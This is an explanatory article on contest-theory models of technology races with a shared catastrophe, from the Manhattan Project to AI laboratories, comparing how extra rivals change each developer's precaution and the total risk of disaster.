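# How the number of rivals affects precaution and total risk in races with a shared catastrophe

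## The contest, the shared disaster and what changes when a rival joins

In a race with a shared disaster, contestants compete for one prize, and each can improve its chance of winning by taking less care, but a catastrophic failure would harm them all, including the winner. The contestants, called "developers" here, may be states at war, companies or research laboratories. Most of the tools for studying such races come from contest theory, the part of game theory about people who exert effort or take risks to win something they cannot all have. Researchers still disagree about how adding a rival affects the care each developer takes and the overall chance of a catastrophe.

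In 1942 the United States and Germany were racing to build an atomic bomb, through the Manhattan Project and the Uranverein. Whichever side built a working bomb could expect a decisive advantage in the war, but physicists on both sides worried that a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to run that risk. He later set a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project continued after the calculated risk came out slightly lower.

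Now suppose a third programme had joined, as strong as the other two and hostile to both. Each side's chance of winning would have fallen from one in two to one in three, and a little extra haste would have been less likely to settle the war in its favour, which is a reason for more care. But there also seems to be a reason for less care, because each side would have had a second rival to fear and to take the prize from, and could have done nothing about that rival's blunders.

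The published models split in the same way. In Polborn's model, a race between two developers is the most reckless, and further rivals make each developer more careful, provided that none values winning more than it fears the disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), going from two AI laboratories to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent, though these figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the inputs come from a scenario. In contrast to Polborn's own model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of doom. The papers make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster and what a newcomer brings.

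### Precaution, total risk and equilibrium

Precaution is what one developer gives up in speed or strength to make disaster less likely. A bomb programme that settles for a smaller yield takes precaution, and so does a laboratory that restricts what its AI system may do on its own. Total risk is the chance that the race ends in disaster, whoever causes it. A conclusion about one developer's precaution does not by itself establish anything about total risk, or vice versa.

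Both depend on what the developers end up choosing, which the models represent as an equilibrium. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the standard definition, due to John Nash, of an equilibrium as a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium is symmetric if all developers also make the same choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone in it, since every developer might prefer that all of them take more care, yet not want to do so alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one way to reach such an equilibrium, in which teams repeatedly cut their safety a little in response to one another.

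### Who can cause the disaster

A model of such a race also needs a rule for combining the developers' choices into one total risk. Three such rules are in use, and which one a model uses matters a good deal.

Under the winner-only rule, only the winner's lack of precaution can cause the disaster, so the total risk is the winner's chance of causing it. Armstrong and his co-authors assume this rule for a race to build the first powerful AI, because the race ends once one team succeeds and the losers' carelessness no longer matters.

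Under the separate-hazards rule, every developer adds its own independent chance of disaster. In Gan's model, which follows this rule, each laboratory takes its own system through a dangerous period, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stood to gain. If each developer has a chance r of causing the disaster, the race ends safely only if all N avoid causing it, which has probability (1 − r)^N.

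Under the worst-developer rule, the same unknown danger threshold applies to everybody, so the total risk depends only on the least careful developer. Polborn assumes this rule, and it fits the burning atmosphere well. If the air catches fire above a certain yield, only the largest bomb matters, and a dozen smaller ones add nothing to the danger. The developers cannot know where the threshold lies, because their calculations may rest on a wrong model. Polborn gives the example of an early hydrogen bomb that exploded with two and a half times the calculated yield because its designers had assumed that one of the isotopes in the fuel was nearly inert. He also applies the rule to criminal gangs fighting over a city. Each gang gains ground by being more violent, but if any of them exceeds some unknown level of violence, the government cracks down on them all.

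### What each developer weighs

A developer can win without a disaster, lose without a disaster, or suffer the disaster. Polborn sets the value of losing safely at 0 and of disaster at −1. Winning is then worth v, the relative prize, which is the gain from winning over losing safely, divided by the loss from disaster to a developer that has not won. Compton's first reaction corresponds to v = 0, since no prospect of victory would have justified any added risk to the planet. With v = 0.1, a developer will accept a gamble only if it is more than ten times as likely to bring victory as disaster. With v = 1, it would be indifferent between losing safely and tossing a coin for victory or disaster, a bet Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse.

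Suppose all developers are equally careful, and one of them considers being slightly less so. It gains some chance of winning, and it adds some chance of disaster. At the point where it has no reason to move further, the two sides are equal:

chance of no disaster × marginal chance of winning × v = added chance of disaster × (1 + v/N)

The marginal chance of winning is how much the developer's chance of winning rises when it takes slightly less precaution. Much of the confusion about the number of rivals comes from mixing this up with the chance of winning itself. The right side includes what the developer stands to lose in a disaster, which is the difference of 1 between disaster and losing the race safely, plus the prize it could have expected, v/N at equal strength.

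A newcomer changes N, and N turns up in several places here.

On the left, Polborn and Gan both hold the value of the prize fixed in their models as developers join. The marginal chance of winning changes by an amount that depends on how strength translates into victory. The chance of avoiding disaster may also change if the newcomer brings a danger of its own.

In the loss on the right, a larger N shrinks only the smaller part, and the 1 stays the same. With v = 0.1 the loss is 1.05 in a race of two, 1.03 in a race of three and 1.01 in a race of ten. With v = 1 it falls further, from 1.5 to 1.33 and then to 1.1. The shared disaster differs in this way from ordinary pollution, where a polluter in a larger group bears a smaller share of the harm it does. Polborn points out that a developer killed by its own bomb is harmed just as much if others die with it.

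The three rules differ in how much one developer's extra carelessness adds to the chance of disaster. Under the worst-developer rule, a developer that is less careful than the others raises the total risk by the full amount, however many rivals it has. A developer that is more careful than the others does not lower the total risk, because they are still testing the threshold. Under the winner-only rule, extra carelessness does harm only if the careless developer wins, so the added chance is divided by N when the developers are equally strong. The loss is then 1 + v rather than 1 + v/N, because the disaster happens only when the developer would otherwise have won the prize. Under the separate-hazards rule, the extra danger counts in full unless another developer has already caused the disaster, so N hardly affects it while the risks are small.

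That last statement assumes that a newcomer does not change the danger at each existing laboratory. Gan's main calculation instead divides a fixed industry hazard equally among N laboratories, so five laboratories together are no more dangerous than two working at the same speed. Gan does this to isolate the change in incentives, and also works through the case in which each laboratory's hazard stays fixed.

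### The chance of winning

To put numbers on the left-hand side, one needs a formula that turns strength into a chance of winning. The usual one goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who introduced it in 1980, and others have since applied it to lobbying, research races and fund-raising lotteries. If x_i is the strength of developer i, its chance of winning is

x_i^α / (x_1^α + x_2^α + … + x_N^α)

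With α = 1 this is a raffle, and strength is the number of tickets. The exponent α is the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At α = 0, all developers are equally likely to win, whatever their strength. As α grows, the strongest developer becomes almost certain to win. If one of two developers is 20 percent stronger than the other, it wins with probability 55 percent when α is 1, 63 percent when α is 3, and more than 99 percent when α is 30. In the races studied here, a developer is stronger the less precaution it takes, so when α is high, a small cut in precaution can greatly raise its chance of winning.

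When all developers are equally strong, the formula gives each a chance of 1/N, for any α. The response to a small proportional rise in strength is α times the developer's own chance times the chance of everybody else, or

α × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) = α(N − 1)/N²

In a raffle between two people, buying 10 percent more tickets should therefore raise a person's chance of winning by about 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points. The exact increase is 2.4 points, from 50 to 52.4 percent. In a raffle among ten people, the same 10 percent adds only 0.9 of a point.

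| Developers (N) | Chance of winning, 1/N | Response to a proportional rise in strength when α = 1, (N − 1)/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Both columns fall, but at different rates. A third developer cuts each rival's chance of winning by a third but its marginal chance by only a ninth. A lone developer's marginal chance is zero, because it wins however careful it is. So the incentive to cut corners to win appears when the first rival joins and, in this formula, is largest with two developers.

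Gan uses a different contest, in which the odds depend on the gap between arrival dates instead of the ratio of strengths. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by a fixed factor. When all laboratories are level, this formula also gives (N − 1)/N². Gan and Polborn therefore agree on how a newcomer reduces the marginal chance of winning, so their opposite answers must come from the other terms of the balance.

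### One developer's count and the count for all

In the ordinary Tullock contest, which uses this formula with no possibility of disaster, contestants buy strength with money. Each chooses how much to spend, loses that money whether or not it wins, and has a chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending. *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests* (Lim, Matros and Turocy, 2013) sets out the standard solution for contestants who care only about their average earnings. Each spends until one more unit of money would add exactly one unit to its expected prize. For a prize worth V, each therefore spends (N − 1)/N² × V, where (N − 1)/N² is the same factor as in the table.

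If the prize is worth 100, each contestant spends 25 when there are two, 22 when there are three, 16 when there are five and 9 when there are ten. Although each spends less as the field grows, total spending rises from 50 with two contestants to 67 with three, 80 with five and 90 with ten, and it approaches the full value of the prize as more join. Each contestant's expected profit falls towards zero, from 25 with two contestants to 1 with ten.

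Corchón shows that individual effort falls as contestants are added in a broad class of contests, not only in the raffle, provided the contestants are identical and the marginal cost of effort does not fall as effort rises. In the examples he solves explicitly, where α is at most 1, total spending rises with each added contestant.

Total risk can similarly rise even when each rival takes more precaution. But unlike spending, which always adds up, risk adds up only under some rules for combining the rivals' individual risks. Suppose two bomb programmes each have a 5 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere. When a third joins, all three take more care, and each programme's risk is now 4 percent. If the hazards are independent, total risk rises from 9.8 to 11.5 percent. If all the programmes are instead testing the same unknown threshold, total risk falls from 5 to 4 percent.

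Polborn's race also differs from the raffle in that loosening a safety rule has no direct cost, whereas raffle contestants pay for their tickets. A developer holds back only because loosening the rule adds to the danger it shares with everyone else. The terms on the right-hand side of the balance determine how much of that added danger the developer takes into account, and whether another rival makes it take more or less into account.

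## Why more rivals can mean less precaution

Another rival makes developers less careful if it reduces the danger each can add by hurrying but leaves what each can gain by hurrying about the same. This happens in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, where only the winner can cause the disaster, and in Gan's race between AI laboratories, where any laboratory can. In both, the danger that one developer adds shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A developer in a crowded field therefore expects to lose less by skipping the same precaution, and total risk rises when all of them skip it.

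### When no team knows its own ability

Armstrong and colleagues give each of N teams a capability c and let it choose a precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, so a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking. If μ is 10, a team that goes from complete safety to no precaution raises its score by only a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 0.1, lowering s by 0.1 is enough to close that gap.

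A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. With e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The relative prize v is e/(1 − e). It equals 1 when e is 0.5, and it grows without limit as e approaches 1, because a disaster would leave a team that expects to lose hardly any worse off. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that the same payoffs fit any disaster that hurts all the developers equally, such as one that leads to a complete ban on the technology.

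In the simplest version of the race, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought in 2013 that this was close to the real state of AI research, because organisations knew their own resources and knowledge but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them lowers its own by a small amount ε. This raises its score by ε, as if its capability lay between ε and μ + ε instead of between 0 and μ. The shift moves a slice of probability of size ε/μ from the bottom of the range, where the team would almost certainly have lost, to above the old top, where no rival can match it. The team's chance of winning therefore rises by ε/μ. This increase is the same for any number of rivals, because a team at the bottom of the range almost certainly loses even to one.

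The cost does depend on N. A less careful team makes a disaster more likely only if it wins, and it would have won anyway with probability 1/N, so it loses ε/N. As for the gain, winning in place of a rival raises the team's payoff from s(1 − e) to s, an improvement of se. The team has no reason to move further when

se/μ = 1/N, or s = μ/(eN)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s, which is 1 − μ/(eN), as long as μ is below eN.

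If e = μ = 1 and every team starts at s = 0.5, a team that lowers s to 0.49 adds 0.01 to its chance of winning. A win is worth 0.5 more to it than a loss, so it gains 0.005. But it loses 0.01 times the chance that it would have won anyway. With two teams, that loss is also 0.005, so neither gains by changing s, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the loss is only 0.002, so all five keep lowering s until it reaches 0.2, where the gain has fallen to 0.002 too and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

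When μ is at least eN, the teams take complete precaution and there is no risk. Adding a team can push eN above μ and make a safe race risky. With μ = 4 and e = 1, a race between two, three or four teams is completely safe. A fifth team raises the chance of disaster to 20 percent, and with ten teams it is 60 percent.

The formula does not apply to a lone team, which wins however cautious it is and so chooses s = 1. With μ = 0.5 and e = 1, putting N = 1 into the formula would give a 50 percent chance of disaster, but the correct chance is zero.

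### When every team can see the others

If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and how careful it can be depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. The leader would like to be careful, but if it takes too much precaution, the second team can overtake it by taking less. To do that, the second team has to set its precaution just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's. It would then win and avoid a disaster with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. These two are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the most precaution the leader can take before overtaking becomes worthwhile. With e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses s = 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

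Extra teams make this race more dangerous because the second-placed team is likely to be closer to the leader. With N teams scattered at random between 0 and μ, the average lead is μ/(N + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(N + 1)) when μ is no larger than e. With e = μ = 1, this is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Like the earlier formula, this one applies only to two or more teams, since a lone team has no rival.

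The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1. When e is 0.5, μ is larger than e, so the figures for the public case come from a slightly longer formula that allows for leaders far enough ahead to take complete precaution.

| Teams (N) | Nobody knows, e = 1 | Nobody knows, e = 0.5 | All public, e = 1 | All public, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% | 53% |
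| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 91% | 82% |

In Polborn's model, extra rivals make developers more careful as long as v is no larger than 1. An enmity of 0.5 is exactly v = 1, yet the e = 0.5 columns show the risk rising with every team that joins. So the two models' results cannot differ merely because Armstrong's teams care more about winning. If enmity is very low, though, extra teams create risk only when there are already many of them. With e = 0.1 and μ = 1, the risk is zero for ten teams that know nothing about capabilities and 9 percent for eleven.

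Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. In general they advise against splitting teams up, although extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In the no-information race with e = μ = 1, a merger helps more when there are fewer teams to begin with. Going from ten teams to nine lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, going from five to four lowers it by five points, and merging the last two lowers it by 50 points, to zero.

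Reducing enmity can lower the risk as much as removing rivals. Bova and colleagues use the model to study a "windfall clause", under which firms promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race then matters less to a firm, because some of the winner's profits still go to causes it cares about. If five firms with an enmity of 1 all pledge half of the prize to causes that each of them values as highly as its own profits, their effective enmity falls to 0.5 in Bova and colleagues' formula. With public capabilities and μ = 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 83 to 67 percent. Cutting the number of firms from five to two would lower it by about as much.

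### How much depends on the spread of ability

In the abstract of the 2016 version, published in *AI and Society*, Armstrong and colleagues say the practical lessons depend on whether the results persist in more realistic models. The assumption that all capabilities between 0 and μ are equally likely is especially important because it sets an upper limit on ability. As more teams join, their capabilities are packed more closely below that limit, and the leader's advantage over the rest shrinks.

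The result can be quite different if capability has no upper limit. Suppose capability follows an exponential distribution, in which weak teams are common and strong ones are increasingly rare. The best team's average lead over the second is then the same with two teams as with ten. In the no-information race, the extra chance of winning that a team gets by cutting its precaution is now proportional to 1/N. The expected loss from cutting precaution is also proportional to 1/N, so N cancels out and the number of teams affects neither precaution nor total risk.

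Research on ordinary contests has found similar effects. Drugov and Ryvkin's *Winner-Take-All Tournaments* shows that when performance depends on both effort and luck, the shape of the distribution of luck determines how extra players affect each player's effort. Their later article, *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, adds that total effort can fall as the number of competitors grows if luck has heavy tails, meaning that extreme luck is fairly common. The contestants do not face a shared disaster, but a team's unknown capability plays the same part in the no-information race as luck does in these contests. An extra team could therefore plausibly make that race safer if capabilities are heavy-tailed.

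This matters for AI because nobody knows which distribution fits. If the leading developers hire from the same pool of people and buy the same chips, a distribution with a ceiling seems to fit, and a newcomer will probably end up close to the others. If progress depends on rare breakthroughs, the best of ten developers might be as far ahead of its nearest rival as the better of two would be.

The argument does not depend on the ceiling. In a Tullock raffle, going from two contestants to ten lowers the marginal chance of winning by about 64 percent and the chance of winning by 80 percent. If a developer can cause a disaster only by winning, its expected harm from cutting corners falls with its chance of winning, while its expected gain falls with the marginal chance. The harm therefore falls more than the gain, and the developer still becomes less careful in a larger field. The effect is much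 weaker than under the ceiling, and most of it comes from the first few rivals. For a raffle, the ratio of the marginal chance to the chance of winning is 0.5 with two developers, 0.67 with three and 0.9 with ten, and it never goes above 1, whereas in the no-information race it grows in proportion to N.

### A race over arrival dates

In Gan's model, each developer chooses how fast to go by deciding what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. It devotes a fixed 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

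Speed is dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research. Gan assumes that a year of such research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Going slowly is also dangerous, because a laboratory then spends more months running systems that might already fail. In the main calculation, the extra research reduces the danger by more than the extra months add to it, so a slower race is safer.

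A laboratory that gets through the takeoff period keeps a business worth B, unless a catastrophe at any of the laboratories destroys all their businesses. One laboratory also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. In the terms used for Polborn's race, v = 3, because the prize is three times what a laboratory that doesn't win it would lose in a catastrophe. Arriving early raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, from 33 percent if all three laboratories arrive together to 55 percent if it is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals.

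If one of three laboratories moving at the same speed delays by a month, its profits arrive a month later and lose 0.25 percent of their value. Its chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 3B, that is a loss of 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of the laboratory's total expected stake of 2B (its business, worth B, plus a one-third chance of the prize). A month's delay therefore costs 2.75 percent in total, and the laboratory will agree to it only if it gets at least that much safety in return.

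But it is one laboratory of three, and in Gan's main calculation each carries a third of the industry's hazard. Its own delay therefore brings only a third of the safety that a month's delay by all three would bring. For one laboratory to hold back alone, a month of delay by the whole industry would have to reduce the hazard by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this figure the hurdle. (The hazard here is cumulative, meaning that it adds up from month to month. A cumulative hazard of 0.01 is almost the same as a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, but at high levels the probability is lower than the hazard.)

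For N laboratories the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize as a share of everything the laboratories stand to gain together. The part Nr comes from the wish to have the profits sooner, and κ(N − 1)π comes from the contest for the prize. Each laboratory goes faster until a further month of delay would be worth as much as the hurdle. Gan proves that both parts rise with every laboratory that joins, whatever the size of the prize, as long as the industry's hazard at a given speed does not change.

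| Laboratories | Cost of a month's delay to one laboratory | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 2.75% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 2.66% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 2.50% | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The share of computing power spent on capability research rises steeply because the value of a month's delay changes rather little with speed, so a moderately higher hurdle leads to a much faster race. With four laboratories, the value of a month's delay is below the hurdle at any speed, so they put all their computing power into capability research except the 5 percent set aside for safety, and a fifth laboratory cannot make them go any faster. The chance of catastrophe rises less steeply than the share, partly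 because computing power doubles every six months in the model. A laboratory that holds back can do much of the same work a little later with more chips, so raising the share from 50 to 95 percent brings the end of the takeoff period forward by only 3.4 months.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

The scenario's 18 months, 75 percent chance of catastrophe and number of companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. The group offers them "for the sake of example" and says that it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan adds the assumption that laboratories racing at full speed spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ so that three laboratories do exactly that. The row for three laboratories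 is therefore an assumption, and only the rows for two, four and five are results of the model.

Those results are sensitive to quantities that nobody has measured. If a head start were half as valuable as Gan assumes, three laboratories would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly lower than the 53 percent for two laboratories in the main calculation. The risk for three laboratories would also fall to 49 percent if the prize were worth B instead of 3B. So an error in either assumption could change the risk as much as adding a third laboratory.

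If the takeoff period lasted 12 months or less at full speed and κ stayed the same, three laboratories would already be racing at the 95 percent limit, so adding a fourth could not make them go faster.

The most important assumption is that the industry's total hazard stays fixed as laboratories join. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the change in incentives. It requires each of the original three laboratories to become a quarter less dangerous when a fourth joins.

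Yet the incentives also depend on this assumption. A laboratory loses 2.50 percent by delaying a month, whether the field has two laboratories or five, so the private reward for speed is the same. The hurdle rises from 5.0 to 12.5 percent only because one laboratory's delay removes half of a month's danger in a field of two and a fifth in a field of five. In the no-information race, the corresponding division by N makes sense because a team has to win before its carelessness can hurt anyone. A similar reason is harder to find in Gan's model, where each newcomer arrives with as much computing power as the others already have and nothing obvious would make their systems safer. When Gan instead keeps each laboratory's hazard fixed, laboratories can slow down as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases worked out.

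## Why developers may join a race they expect to end badly

Armstrong's and Gan's models start with developers already competing, but a developer could also stay out, and one that thinks disaster is likely would seem to have good reason to. The usual argument for joining anyway is that staying out protects nobody. If the others carry on and one of them causes a catastrophe, the developers that stayed out suffer it too, and they have given up their chance of the prize for nothing.

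If this reply is right, the number of rivals affects who enters the race as well as how careful the entrants are. The reply could also explain how a developer can sincerely warn about a technology while spending heavily to build it.

### Racing at a negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm splits its limited resources between speed and safety.

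When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of doom rises. A raffle suggests one reason why. If two people hold 50 tickets each, one more ticket raises a person's chance of winning by about 0.5 percentage points. If ten people hold ten each, it raises that chance by about 0.9 points. Similarly, a firm with a smaller share of the pool gains more from moving one more unit of its resources into speed.

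The model also has a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI in markets below that size, but in larger markets they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

When more firms compete for the same prize, the race can become worth less than nothing to each of them, even if the risk of disaster stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the relative prize v is 1 and the risk of disaster is 20 percent. With two equal firms, each has a 40 percent chance of winning safely, so the race is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to each. With five equal firms, that chance falls to 16 percent, and the race is worth 0.16 − 0.2 = −0.04 to each. If the risk also rises as firms join, the value turns negative with fewer firms.

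A firm above the critical size would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it can only decide for itself. In a 2026 account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, where two of the model's authors work, Dziuda says that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may have a selfish reason to support regulation, because a rule that binds everybody reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

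Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also changes the conditional risk of doom, the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe once somebody has built it. That risk falls if the number of firms is below the critical size and rises if it is above. Dziuda explains the fall by saying that better-funded firms can pursue both safety and new capability. This cannot be the full explanation, since extra resources would also help firms in a crowded market pursue both.

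Whether firms want AGI to come sooner probably explains the rest. Below the critical size they do, so they spend on speed both to beat their rivals and to bring forward something they expect to be good. But a 10 percent increase in speed saves about eleven months when AGI is ten years away, and only about one month when it is a year away. Well-funded firms are close to AGI anyway, so they gain less by bringing it forward and can put more into safety. Above the critical size, firms would rather AGI came later, so they spend less on speed than they otherwise would. If they are well funded, though, spending less delays AGI only slightly, so the wish to win affects their choice more.

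### A loss that both sides bear

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster does not affect whether developers go ahead. In the model, two states can each deploy AGI at any time, and the first to do so ends the race. Longer safety research raises the chance p that the deployed system is safe. The first state pays a cost I to deploy. If the system is safe, the second state gets a share S of its value V, and the first keeps the rest. If it is unsafe, both states lose D.

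Deploying first is worth (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Being second is worth SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines. When Tan sets them equal to find the point at which a state would just be willing to deploy, it drops out and leaves

V = I / ((1 − 2S)p)

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 10, and the system has an even chance of being safe. Deploying is then better than being second whenever V is above 20. If V is 60 and D is 100, the expected value is −30 for deploying and −50 for being second. If D is 1,000, the values are −480 and −500, so deploying is still better by 20.

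A state with no rival to fear would deploy only if deploying had a positive expected value, which requires V to be above 120 when D = 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 20 to 120, the "suicide region" and points out that it grows with D. (The paper's formula here subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the gap does widen.) The lower threshold stays at 20, so a larger D does not make any state deploy that would otherwise have waited. It raises the upper threshold, which widens the range of prizes for which deploying has a negative expected value.

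Unlike the size of a disaster, its probability still matters, because a disaster also destroys the prize. If the chance of a safe system falls from 50 to 10 percent, the lower threshold rises from 20 to 100.

The cancellation also depends on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, its rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. If the rival instead needs another month, and a month of research raises the chance of a safe system from 50 to 51 percent, the size of the disaster affects which choice is better. With V = 60 and D = 100, deploying first is still better by 19, but with D = 10,000, waiting is better by 80.

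Tan makes a similar point by contrasting AGI with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to refrain. Tan also accepts that a leading state would weigh the full harm of a disaster if it could verify that its rival was far from deploying. He distinguishes his game from an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND, a policy research institute, in which states choose whether to accelerate. By Tan's account, states in that model can settle into stable cooperation if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan instead assumes that the race is already under way and that the opponent accelerates by default. His result therefore describes how a state should act if its rival is about to deploy, and cannot be evidence that the rival will deploy.

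For races with more than two players, Tan claims only that the cancellation is robust, because D is still in everybody's payoff and cancels when any two payoffs are compared. He leaves a formal treatment to future research and does not say that an additional rival would make anyone deploy sooner, but his formula suggests a small effect of this kind. If the losers divide the share S equally, each gets less when there are more of them, which makes losing worse. With S = 0.2 and the other figures as before, the prize needed to justify deployment falls from 33 with two players to 29 with three and 26 with ten. If the winner takes everything, the number of players does not affect the prize needed.

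### A test of the argument

This calculation does not come from any of these papers. It uses the earlier payoffs of v for winning, 0 for losing safely and −1 for disaster. A developer that stays out gets 0 if there is no disaster and −1 if there is. Entry is free, and the N developers, including the newcomer, are equally strong. Each has a chance r of causing the disaster.

Take the separate-hazards rule first, and let Q be the chance that none of the others causes a disaster.

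Staying out is worth Q − 1

Joining is worth Q(1 − r)(1 + v/N) − 1

Joining is better by Q × [(1 − r)(1 + v/N) − 1]

Q multiplies the whole difference between joining and staying out. If the others are almost certain to cause a disaster, the newcomer has less at stake, but a bad decision does not become a good one. Q does not affect the best level of precaution either, because a developer in the race does best by maximizing (1 − r)(1 + v × its chance of winning), which does not contain Q. So despair about rivals is no reason to join a race or to take less care in one. If joining has an upfront cost, despair is a reason to stay out, because the developer expects a smaller chance of the prize for the same cost.

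More rivals make joining less attractive because they reduce the newcomer's chance of winning. With v = 1 and r = 10 percent, the eighth developer can expect to gain by joining, the ninth to break even and the tenth to lose.

Under the winner-only rule, by contrast, somebody will win whether or not the newcomer joins, so the disaster happens with probability r either way.

Staying out is worth −r

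Joining is worth (1 − r)v/N − r

Joining is better by (1 − r)v/N

A newcomer's expected gain from joining is positive whenever there is a prize and any chance of surviving to enjoy it. If the newcomer wins, it displaces a rival whose victory would have been just as dangerous, so its own danger doesn't add to the risk it would have faced anyway. Tan's cancellation works the same way, since in his game only the state that deploys can cause the disaster.

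The table gives the gain from taking part when v = 1. The first results column is for a developer with no rivals, which could prevent the danger altogether by not building.

| Chance that a developer causes disaster (r) | No rivals | Joining two rivals, separate hazards | Joining two rivals, winner-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.40 | −0.03 | 0.23 |
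| 70% | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

At 70 percent, a developer would not build the technology alone. Under the winner-only rule, it still joins two others who are building it, as the argument predicts. Under separate hazards it stays out, because its own system would reduce whatever chance it has of surviving.

How much joining endangers everyone else also depends on the rule. If each developer poses a danger of 10 percent, a third developer raises total risk from 19 to 27 percent under separate hazards. Under the winner-only rule, total risk stays at 10 percent unless the newcomer leads the developers to take less precaution, as in Armstrong's race. The excuse that others would have done it anyway is therefore fairly good when a developer replaces an equally dangerous winner, but poor when it adds a separate hazard.

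The winner-only result weakens if the newcomer is more dangerous than the developers it might displace. A newcomer with a danger of 80 percent would still gain by joining a race against two rivals with a danger of 70 percent, but one with a danger of 90 percent would not. A newcomer that is safer than its rivals has another reason to join, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". In his model this premium equals D times the difference in safety, so it is largest for those who fear the disaster most. Developers can easily persuade themselves that they are safer than their rivals, and Tan argues that this belief alone makes them deploy earlier. If each of two rivals thinks it is the safer one, both will deploy earlier.

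A developer's decision to join a race also depends on how it views a rival's victory. In the calculation, losing safely has the same value as a world in which nobody builds the technology. A state that considers defeat far worse than the present might refuse to build alone but still join a race, even under separate hazards. It would join because it feared the rival's success, not because it thought disaster was coming anyway.

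### Whether the others will go ahead

The calculation also assumes that joining won't change how the others behave. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Even a moderate response can reverse the decision. In the separate-hazards example with a danger of 10 percent, two rivals on their own have an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If the newcomer's arrival makes them hurry enough to lower that chance below 67.5 percent, the newcomer does better by staying out.

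One developer's restraint can also influence its rivals. The Harris School reports that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. The response is weaker in Gan's model, where the other laboratories slow only part of the way when one adopts the pace that all of them would choose together.

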